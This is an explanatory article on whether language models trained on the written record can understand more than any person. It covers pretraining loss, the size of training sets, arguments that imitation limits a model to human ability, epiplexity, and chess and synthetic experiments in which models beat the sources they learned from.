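# Can training on the written record produce understanding beyond any individual person?

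## What would it mean for a model to understand more than any person?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to predict text from an enormous body of existing writing, including web pages, books, scientific papers, forum arguments, and computer code. People wrote nearly all of it, and no one person could read more than a tiny fraction. Researchers and philosophers therefore argue over whether a system that learned from so many people's writing can come to understand things that no individual person understands.

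"Written record" here means all the text people have ever produced. Models train on the part that developers can obtain in digital form.

### How a language model is made

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a token averages about three quarters of a word. The developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unusually detailed technical report on a model the company built from scratch, describes a list of 200,019 tokens.

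For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token on that list comes next. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, uses the example "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "dog". The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to supply them. Training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities. Microsoft's model has about 962 billion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them in any one prediction. After each batch of text, the training software works out which small change to each parameter would have made the actual next tokens more probable, and shifts the parameter a little that way. Training on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million takes roughly 220,000 rounds of adjustment. This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and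 it produces a base model.

The quantity that the adjustments push down is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the value for that token. The final figure is the average of these values over all the tokens. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, 1 in 100 adds 4.6, and certainty adds nothing, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

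Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same measurement on another scale. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers use the measure to compare their models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. Raschka describes the test material as computer code held out from training. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 options to 2.1, which looks modest given how much the models differ in ability.

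The loss will never reach zero, because writers make choices that can't be predicted from the preceding text, and even a perfect predictor would be unsure about those. When Microsoft AI forecast the results of larger training runs, it fitted the curve L = A × C^(−α) + E, where L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and A and α are constants that describe how fast the loss falls as compute increases. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used.

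Pachocki calls the trained model a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In information theory, a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better can also compress it more. Microsoft's training set held about 29 trillion distinct tokens, or close to 120 terabytes at roughly four bytes each, while the model's parameters, at two bytes each, take up less than two terabytes. A model can and does store particular passages, but it has no room for all of them, so for most of the text it has to rely on regularities that hold across many documents.

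The model writes by sampling. It picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable tokens. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the model draws them at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and near zero the model almost always picks the top candidate.

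A base model can reliably do little except continue text, so developers train it further. The most important of these later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and software rewards the good attempts. The attempts often include a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives access to it. Researchers disagree about how far this is true. Their disagreement matters here because an ability that first appears after reinforcement learning may come less from the written record than it seems to.

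### How much a model reads

A person who read 250 words a minute, four hours a day, for 60 years would read 60,000 words a day and about 1.3 billion words in total, or 1.75 billion tokens. Few people read nearly that much.

Among developers who disclose a total, Xiaomi reports the largest recent figure: its page *MiMo-V2.5* describes a model trained on about 48 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab used 45 trillion for its model Inkling. Both models trained on more than text, and Inkling's tokens cover text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are a better comparison with a human reader because they are text and code, and the company excluded AI-generated writing as far as it could.

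| Training material | Tokens | Lifetimes of reading |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, all media (Xiaomi) | 48 trillion | 27,000 |
| Inkling, all media (Willison) | 45 trillion | 26,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1, text and code (Microsoft AI) | 30 trillion | 17,000 |
| General web text within that set | 4.5 trillion | 2,600 |
| Books and journals within that set, each counted once | 0.6 trillion | 340 |

The lower rows are included because the headline ratio somewhat overstates the model's advantage. More than half of Microsoft's mixture, 54.6 per cent, is computer code, which few people read for four hours a day. Books and journals, the categories closest to a scholar's reading, come to about 340 lifetimes. Token counts also depend on how text is divided. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model with strong Korean abilities, gives 12.5 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with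 any of the others it compares. And people hear language as well as read it. None of this closes the gap. A person who heard ten times as much as our reader reads would still be more than a thousand lifetimes short of Microsoft's total. Rothschild puts the difference at "orders of magnitude", and the comparison doesn't support much more precision than that.

The largest training sets may be bigger than any in the table. Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, has no figure even for the computation used to train about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading models.

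These training sets are vast, but they fall well short of the whole written record. They cannot include books and archives that nobody has scanned, or most private letters, medical notes and internal company papers. Microsoft AI used no private customer data unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it. It licensed some of its material, and its web crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file a site's owner can use to turn crawlers away. Other developers set different limits, but all of them face copyright restrictions and material they cannot access. The written record itself also leaves out what people know but never wrote down.

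The gaps are widest outside English. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on more than 160 languages, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). People speak some 7,000 languages, and a language's inclusion among the 160 reveals little about its share of the training text. In the mixture described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), English makes up between 73 and 90 per cent, depending on the stage of training. This imbalance is partly the developers' choice. Microsoft, for example, had 8.1 trillion tokens of general multilingual text ready and used half a trillion. Some languages also have little text available. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English-Nepali model, puts all the public Nepali text its developers could practically obtain at 4.18 billion tokens. If those tokens convert to reading time at the same rate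 as in English, that is between two and three lifetimes of reading. A model's advantage over a well-read person, which is overwhelming in English, nearly vanishes if one counts only what it has read in Nepali.

### Three ways to go beyond a person

A working definition of understanding a subject is grasping how its facts depend on one another, well enough to explain them and to handle new cases. Someone may know only from a teacher that ice floats. A person who understands why it floats can say that water expands as it freezes, use this to explain why a lake freezes from the top, and work out what would happen in a lake of some liquid whose solid form sinks. Rothschild sets a similar bar for what he calls domain-general reasoning, which means regularly making reasonably good inferences across many kinds of subject, in a way that goes beyond memorising. Philosophers disagree about whether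 a system could do all this and still understand nothing. The working definition leaves that question open, and we can test whether a system meets it.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and varies by subject, so "more than any person" could mean at least three different things.

A model's understanding may be *wider* than any person's, in that it is competent in more fields. The same model might give serviceable answers about a clause in a Danish lease, a fault in a diesel pump and the metre of a Latin poem. Specialists could answer each of these questions, but it would be hard to find one person who could answer all three, let alone a thousand questions as varied.

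A model's understanding may be *better*, meaning that the model does some particular task better than every person whose writing it learned from. For example, a model trained on the case notes of a thousand doctors might name the right illness more often than the best of them. It could be better in this sense even if it knew nothing outside medicine.

Or the understanding may be *new*, meaning that the model is right about something nobody had worked out. A correct proof of an open conjecture would qualify, even if the same model made arithmetic mistakes that a schoolchild would catch.

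These are different standards. A university faculty unsurprisingly knows about more subjects than any one of its members. To achieve something new, a model has to understand more than all of its sources combined.

There is little dispute that a model can cover more fields than any person. Time limits how many fields a person can learn, since each takes years, but a model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading does not face that limit. Rothschild already took it as uncontroversial that the models of 2024 "can do things that no single person can", while listing weaknesses that people do not share. The depth of models' competence in each field is still open to question.

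The other two are disputed. In the case of the doctors, pretraining pushes the model towards what the thousand wrote, including their wrong diagnoses, and it is not obvious how imitating them could make it better than the best of them. The argument about new results has shifted because models now produce them. According to OpenAI, as reported by overfeed.news, the model with a loss of about 0.76 began to deliver groundbreaking results in mathematics. People still disagree about whether such results come from patterns spread across the written record that no reader had put together, or from what developers added after pretraining. In both cases, sceptics start from the thought that a machine built to predict what people write should end up, at best, about as good as those people.

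## Does learning to predict human text limit a model to human ability?

The sceptics' thought has a precise form. Let Q stand for the true probabilities of human writing, meaning how often people continue any given passage in each possible way, and let P stand for the model's probabilities. Over a very large amount of such text, the model's average loss is

average loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The entropy, H(Q), is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore matches the probabilities of human writing exactly, including how often each common error occurs.

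Training can penalise a model for being right more often than the people who wrote its training text. Suppose those people answer a question correctly 30 per cent of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 70 per cent. A model that matches those rates has an average loss of 0.61 at that point in the text. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent and the wrong one 1 per cent has an average loss of 3.23, so pretraining pushes it back towards the wrong answer.

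A model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so a good model predicts a pharmacologist's answer after the opening of a pharmacology textbook and a rumour after the opening of a rumour thread. This raises the limit on its ability only to the level of the best writer in the data, since a perfect imitation of a great mathematician is no better than the mathematician. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining on human data can take a model past human intelligence, though they grant that such reasoning makes the opposite belief reasonable.

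The argument covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from the results of its own attempts. Even for pretraining, the formula describes how a perfect model continues the kinds of text people write, but implies little about how it would continue prompts unlike any of them. It also doesn't specify how much a program must be able to work out to get its probabilities right.

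### Asking for a person who does not exist

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the argument that learning to predict human text limits a model to human ability with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever agreed that, on the surface, a system that learns to predict people can only copy them. But he said that if the model is good enough, one can ask it, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" The model may be able to extrapolate how such a person would behave even if no such person exists.

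When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of ordinary people. To predict their words well, a model has to capture what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Once it has learned how different characteristics shape what people write, it can combine those characteristics in a way that no real person does.

There is some reason to expect that a model can extrapolate slightly beyond the ability shown in its training data. People of very different skill have written about the same problems, so a model can learn what changes as writers improve. Better mathematicians, for instance, test special cases and notice unstated assumptions. A model that extended this trend a little might write like a person who was never careless. It might also combine a statistician's caution with a field biologist's knowledge, which few people do.

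Further from the training text, nothing in pretraining keeps the extrapolation accurate. The loss compares predictions only with existing text, so two models could have the same loss on everything people have written and still contradict each other when asked to answer as an imaginary genius, and the loss would not favor the correct one. Ordinary people have also written plenty of text in the voice of the exceptionally wise, such as dialogue in novels and advertisements for gurus. The most likely continuation of a prompt that calls for a genius may therefore be an ordinary writer's convincing imitation of one.

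Sutskever thought the method would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His reply shows that imitating people does not rule out surpassing them, but establishing whether a particular answer is right still takes a proof, an experiment or some other check outside the text.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, also argued in 2023 against the idea that learning to predict human text limits a model to human ability. He said that predicting a piece of text can take more ability than writing it.

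His clearest example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short, random-looking string of characters. Computing the string is easy, but for a well-designed function, the only known practical way to recover the text is to guess texts and hash each one until the strings match. Suppose a writer picks eight random lowercase letters, runs the function once to compute their hash, and publishes the hash followed by the letters. Someone reading from left to right sees the hash first and must predict the letters from 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. To predict them with confidence, the reader would have to invert the function, which the writer never did and probably could not do.

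Hashes are rare in ordinary writing, but predicting text is also harder than writing it when the writer had information that the reader lacks. In the results section of a scientific paper, the researchers report what their instruments measured, which they may have had no idea of beforehand. To give the true result a high probability, a model that has read only the introduction and methods must work out how that part of the world behaves. The 2026 essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors writing case notes on a new disease can record that a patient arrived with a cough and later developed a fever without understanding the disease, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict each next symptom accurately.

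Fiction can have the same structure. Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 remark by Sutskever about a murder mystery that reveals the killer's name near the end. To predict the name, a model must solve the case from the clues, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues.

Yudkowsky applied the point to human error as well. A model that predicts exactly which mistake a pupil will make in long division may have to represent both the correct method and the way this pupil departs from it. It would still write the wrong answer, so its output would look no better than the pupil's. The limit argument restricts what a perfect imitator writes but not what it can compute. This example is weaker than the hash, though, because the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to follow the same faulty procedure, and nobody can predict a random slip.

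These cases show that the training objective doesn't limit a model to human ability, but not that a model will get close to making the hard predictions. Some text is inherently unpredictable. In a transcript of dice rolls, no predictor can do better than assigning each number a probability of one in six. Other text is predictable in principle, but training gets almost no signal for learning to predict it. Pretraining improves a model through small adjustments, each of which must make the right tokens slightly more probable, and a partly correct method of inverting a hash usually predicts no better than having no method at all. A single hash also makes no noticeable difference to an average over trillions of tokens.

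The case notes are more promising because improvement there can be gradual. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". A stronger model can use the patient's age, and a still stronger one can use the order of the symptoms. Each step lowers the loss a little. The objective doesn't determine whether a model reaches a real theory of the disease or stops at a collection of useful associations.

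The latest models are still getting better at prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The test material came from OpenAI's own code, so these figures are poor evidence about predicting case notes or experimental results, but they do show that models had not reached the lowest possible loss on that material.

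### How people compare with models at prediction

People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token, the task on which models train. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people guessed each next token in passages from web pages, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, scored 56 per cent on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/7,700 as many parameters as Microsoft's recent model, beat every player. Practice helped little, as even the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

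Accuracy counts only the top guess, while models are trained to assign good probabilities to all the options. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token, so the researchers had 54 people play another game. Players saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small model. They then chose how likely the first was to be real, from 1 to 99 per cent. Each answer gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for the two candidates. Since a person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to one, the researchers could use many of these ratios to estimate the probability people give to the true token, and then calculate perplexity. On 1,640 comparisons, people again did worse than small models.

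The second result is less secure. Some players found the scoring confusing, and perplexity heavily penalizes overconfidence. The first game was also flawed because players had to guess in the model's tokens, which are sometimes fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. They still concluded that even the best people were very unlikely to beat substantially larger models. A previously cited comparison had put people ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3, but the human figure was extrapolated from ratings of how human some sentences sounded.

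More recent evidence comes from reading times. Researchers cannot observe human predictions directly, so they have traditionally asked volunteers to fill in the next word of a fragment. This method cannot reliably estimate low probabilities, as *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains. But people read predictable words faster, so researchers can check whether the words a model rates as unlikely are the ones that slow people down. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews this work. For years, better predictors matched human reading times more closely. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed because the newer models assigned upcoming words far higher probabilities than readers did.

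Oh and Linzen trace the difference to two kinds of memory. Models retain facts that most readers never learned or have forgotten, such as Elvis Presley's birth in Tupelo. They can also recall the text they are processing almost perfectly, so when a passage repeats, they can predict the second copy with near certainty, while people do much worse. So part of the advantage in prediction has little to do with insight. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that models may have won the 2022 game by storing more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

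Small models surpassed people at predicting text years ago, so human performance does not limit models at that task. Yet those models wrote less coherently than the people they beat. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect the meaning. Being better than people at prediction is therefore weak evidence of understanding more than they do.

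### Can processing text add anything to it?

A different objection starts from a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, X the text people wrote about it, and Y anything computed from the text, such as a trained model. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the text cannot produce information about the world that the text lacked. If a nineteenth-century ship sank and left no trace in any document, no amount of training will reveal where.

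The theorem is true, but it doesn't establish the limit the sceptic needs. It limits a model's information about the world to what is in X, the whole of the training text, and no person has read more than a small fraction of that text. A model could therefore contain far more information about the world than any individual without violating the inequality. The theorem also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could derive every consequence of a list of axioms and would learn nothing from a mathematician's proof. People can't see all those consequences at once, so a proof can tell them something new and useful.

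Finzi and colleagues built a measure of information for readers with limited computing power. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to store the data with that program's help. A longer program reduces the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds in length. The length of the program with the smallest total is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a reader with this much time can extract. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to the reader. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and high entropy, and an endlessly repeated pattern has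 little of either. When the researchers compared equal numbers of tokens of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

By this measure, computation can create information. The paper proves this for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. For a time-limited reader, the entropy rises by almost n − k bits, although the generator is a fixed procedure that adds no information in the older sense. The proof is about random-looking output, though, and a sceptic could fairly say that nobody doubted computers could produce that.

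The evidence about useful structure comes mainly from experiments. In one, researchers trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The model was given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, it quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, it made no progress. With rule 54, it kept improving as training went on and learned a lot of structure, although all three rules are equally short.

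In another experiment, a model trained only on prediction learned a method that the program generating its data never used. The program made a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the sequence and the table with some entries missing. It learned to use the entries it could see and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program never estimated anything because it had the full table, much as the novelist skipped the detective work that a reader of the murder mystery has to do.

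Such inference can require an impractical amount of computation. When the researchers hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton, the computation the model needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is a small version of the hash problem, and it supports the earlier doubt about whether training ever reaches the hard part of the loss.

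The order of a text affects what a limited reader can learn from it. In Yudkowsky's example, the eight random letters hold about 38 bits. If the letters come first, a reader who can run the hash function has only those 38 bits to predict, since the hash follows from them. If the 256-bit hash comes first, a reader who cannot search all 209 billion possibilities has about 294 bits to predict in the same text. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order with chess records. Some models saw the moves and then the final position, which follows from them mechanically. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led there. The second order was harder to predict, but models trained on it extracted more structure. After further training, they did as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

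These settings are small and artificial. Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much larger the best predictive program can be than the program that produced the data. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, whatever that structure is about, so it does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

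## How can a model outperform every person it learned from?

A model can extract a great deal of structure from text and still do no better at any task than the people who wrote it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a precise meaning to doing better. Suppose k people answer questions from the same pool, and a reward r(x, y) scores each answer y to a question x. Write R(f) for the average reward that a person or model f earns on the test questions. A model f̂ trained to imitate people f₁ to fₖ achieves *transcendence* if

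R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum is over all k people, the model's sources.

Outperforming every person is easier than it sounds, because each person is scored on the whole test. A model trained on doctors' case notes could outscore every doctor on a mixed set of cases and still score lower than the cardiologist on heart cases. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls beating the best individual "strong" superhuman performance. He uses "super-strong" for beating the best person on each question.

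### Why exact imitation falls short

Zhang and colleagues begin with a proof that exact imitation can't achieve transcendence. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the probabilities that its sources give it:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x)

The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the expected rewards of the people it learned from, R(f̂) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ), and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three people score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the model scores 60 per cent on average.

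The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model samples at a temperature of 1, so that it gives each answer exactly as often as people do. If either assumption fails, a model can outperform its best source.

### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose people answer a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, with their errors spread evenly over 20 wrong answers at 4 per cent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's 0.20 becomes 0.04 and each wrong answer's 0.04 becomes 0.0016. The wrong answers now total 0.032, so the right one has 0.04 out of 0.072, or 56 per cent.

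Now suppose that 40 per cent of people share one misconception, 20 per cent are still right, and the other 40 per cent scatter over 20 further answers. The same arithmetic makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Right, if errors scatter | Right, if 40 per cent share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 6% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most common answer, in effect holding a vote among its sources. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong one, even without a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it does so when it always picks its top answer.

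A model can outperform its source even when it learns from only one person. A bookkeeper might know the correct procedure but make random slips in one entry out of ten. A model trained on enough of these entries will learn the slips as scattered, improbable alternatives, and will leave them out when sampled at a low temperature.

A vote can also correct people whose usual answer is wrong. Suppose one doctor gives the right diagnosis 40 per cent of the time and wrongly says "asthma" the other 60, while a second is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise says "bronchitis". Each doctor's most common answer is wrong. Averaging their answers gives the right diagnosis 40 per cent and each wrong one 30, so the right diagnosis wins the vote.

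### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormers, on games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model's training data included only games by players rated no higher than a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given a board or the rules. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

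The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. On the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher should score about 95 per cent, so the first model was much stronger than everyone it learned from. At higher temperatures, the advantage disappeared.

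Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the 1000-rated model, the researchers compared each move with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by over 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, by playing sensibly until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and keeps the sensible moves.

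Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. A person who gets each step of a calculation right 95 per cent of the time will complete 40 steps without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. A model that removed the random slips could regularly produce a whole calculation or game that its sources would rarely manage, even though each step was familiar to them.

The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that occurred often, they found that players' moves varied most in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data, and least in the 1500 data. They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The errors stronger players still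 make may be errors of understanding, which they have in common.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the measure leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once. Later matches count against another possible explanation, that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) tested a larger chess model against the ChessFormer trained on games up to 1500 and against Chess-GPT, which is about ChessFormer's size and also reads games as characters. The larger model finished 363 rating points ahead of ChessFormer but only 166 ahead of Chess-GPT. A model of ChessFormer's size can evidently play better than ChessFormer did, though differences in training may explain part of the gap.

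Badanin's other results show how much the theory depends on a model being able to imitate its sources. Badanin trained 14 versions of the larger model, each on the games of one top player, including Kasparov and Fischer. All of them always played the most probable legal move, yet their strength stayed within 40 points of the model they started from. The version that moved closest to its player, Hikaru Nakamura, lost the most strength. Grandmasters calculate many moves ahead, while these models choose a move without search. The models also had only thousands of games by each player to learn from. Voting removes random errors, but it can't replace calculation the model can't do.

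A model can sometimes surpass a strong source. *Chessformer* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2024 experiment despite its name, describes a model that surpassed an earlier version of the chess program Leela after learning from games that version generated. The source was a program, and the newer model also had a different design, so the result provides little evidence about voting among people.

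### Voting on tokens and voting on answers

In chess, people often face the same early positions, and each move can naturally be treated as a vote. Text is harder because an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening each token separately is not the same as favouring the most probable complete answer.

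Suppose a problem has two possible first steps. One has a probability of 40 per cent and always leads to the same correct solution. The other has a probability of 60 per cent and leads to six different wrong solutions, each with an overall probability of 10 per cent. The correct solution is the most common, so it would win a vote on complete answers. But a model that chooses token by token is more likely to take the wrong first step. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises the probability of each step to the fourth power before rescaling, which reduces the chance of a correct solution from 40 per cent to about 16. Doing the same to the probabilities of the complete solutions would increase it to about 98 per cent.

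Karan and Du approximate the vote on complete answers by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft. Their program picks a random point, has the model write a new ending from there, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. The method substantially improved base models' scores on mathematics, coding and science questions without further training, but it is slow. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) made it more than ten times faster by adjusting each token's probability according to how probable its continuations are. The model estimates how probable they are by writing a few of them.

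These results show that the most probable complete answer is often better than a typical one. They don't show that it is better than the best person in the training data, because nobody measured how well the people in that data would have done. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but their test has the same limitation. Chess remains the clearest demonstration because players have ratings, which can be compared with the model's.

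### Learning from the right people

Real writers answer different questions. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that predicts the likely author's answer will lean towards the lawyers on legal questions. Cunningham described this effect in 2023 as specialisation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it *skill selection*, and calls removing errors by voting *skill denoising*.

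Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 10 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 50 per cent. Suppose also that the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the text about law and the cryptographer writes the rest, with the shares reversed for cryptography. On a legal question, a model that imitates this text gives the lawyer's answer 80 per cent of the time and the cryptographer's 20 per cent, so it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time. It does equally well on cryptography, so it beats both people on the whole test, even at a temperature of 1 and without any voting.

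Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any two sources, a and b, must meet for this to work:

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is a source's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that this source wrote the text on it, and E is the average over the test questions. In the example, the lawyer leads on legal questions by 0.8 in reward and 0.6 in share of the text, and the product is 0.48. On cryptography, both differences are negative, and the product is again 0.48. On average, the person who writes more about a question must also be better at it.

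Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee transcendence. Suppose one person is right 90 per cent of the time in every field and another is right 60 per cent of the time. If the better one writes 80 per cent of everything, the average is positive, but the model scores 84 per cent, below the better person. For selection to work at a temperature of 1, each source has to be better than the other at something. The condition also applies only at that temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on specialists who guess at random outside their fields can outperform all of them at low temperature, even when they all write equally about everything.

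The example of the lawyer and cryptographer also shows that this kind of success can be modest. The model's 74 per cent is better than either person's overall score but worse than the lawyer's 90 per cent on law. Someone who could ask the right specialist each time would do better than the model. Skill selection by itself mostly gives a model a wider range of skills than any person, although sampling at a low temperature can also remove the specialists' own random errors.

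Abreu and colleagues tested both effects on a network of invented facts. They took the structure of a real collection of facts about people, places and occupations, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the model couldn't have seen the answers before. They created artificial sources, each with its own mixture of true and false beliefs, and generated paragraphs from those beliefs. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

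In the denoising test, each source knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and had its own false belief about each of the others. With 100 sources, the model answered over 80 per cent correctly when it always chose its most probable token. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as an individual source. The number of sources matters because each one consistently repeats its false beliefs. With five sources, only one on average knows any given fact, so the truth is no more common than each error. With 100, about 20 agree on the truth while the other 80 are divided among many errors.

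In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise, and each source knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. A setting called α controlled how closely sources kept to what they knew. With enough sources, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely sources kept to what they knew. But the test covered only values of α between 0.8 and 1. Even at 0.8, a source was five times as likely to write down a fact from an area it knew perfectly as one from an area it knew nothing about, and many people on the internet are less selective than that.

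### Recognising an expert

A model can favour experts only if something in the text distinguishes them. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, studied this with simulated travellers on a 20-by-20 grid, where some squares carried a large penalty. Experts took the best route around those squares, while novices ignored the penalty and walked straight through until an expert corrected their route.

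The researchers trained some models on routes with markers showing whether an expert or a novice was in control, and others on the same routes without markers. When purely expert routes made up only 0.5 per cent of the data, models trained with markers found the best route 30 per cent of the time if the prompt included the expert marker. Models trained without markers almost never did, and in general their success was proportional to the share of expert routes in the data. The 0.5 per cent figure somewhat understates how much expert data the models with markers needed, because their data also labelled the experts' corrections of novices.

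Models also came to depend on the markers. A model trained with markers on every route failed completely when the prompt omitted the marker, but a model trained with markers on only some routes did better. For similar reasons, a chatbot user who writes a question in the style of a confused forum post may get a worse answer than the model could give, unless later training has taught it to answer like an expert by default.

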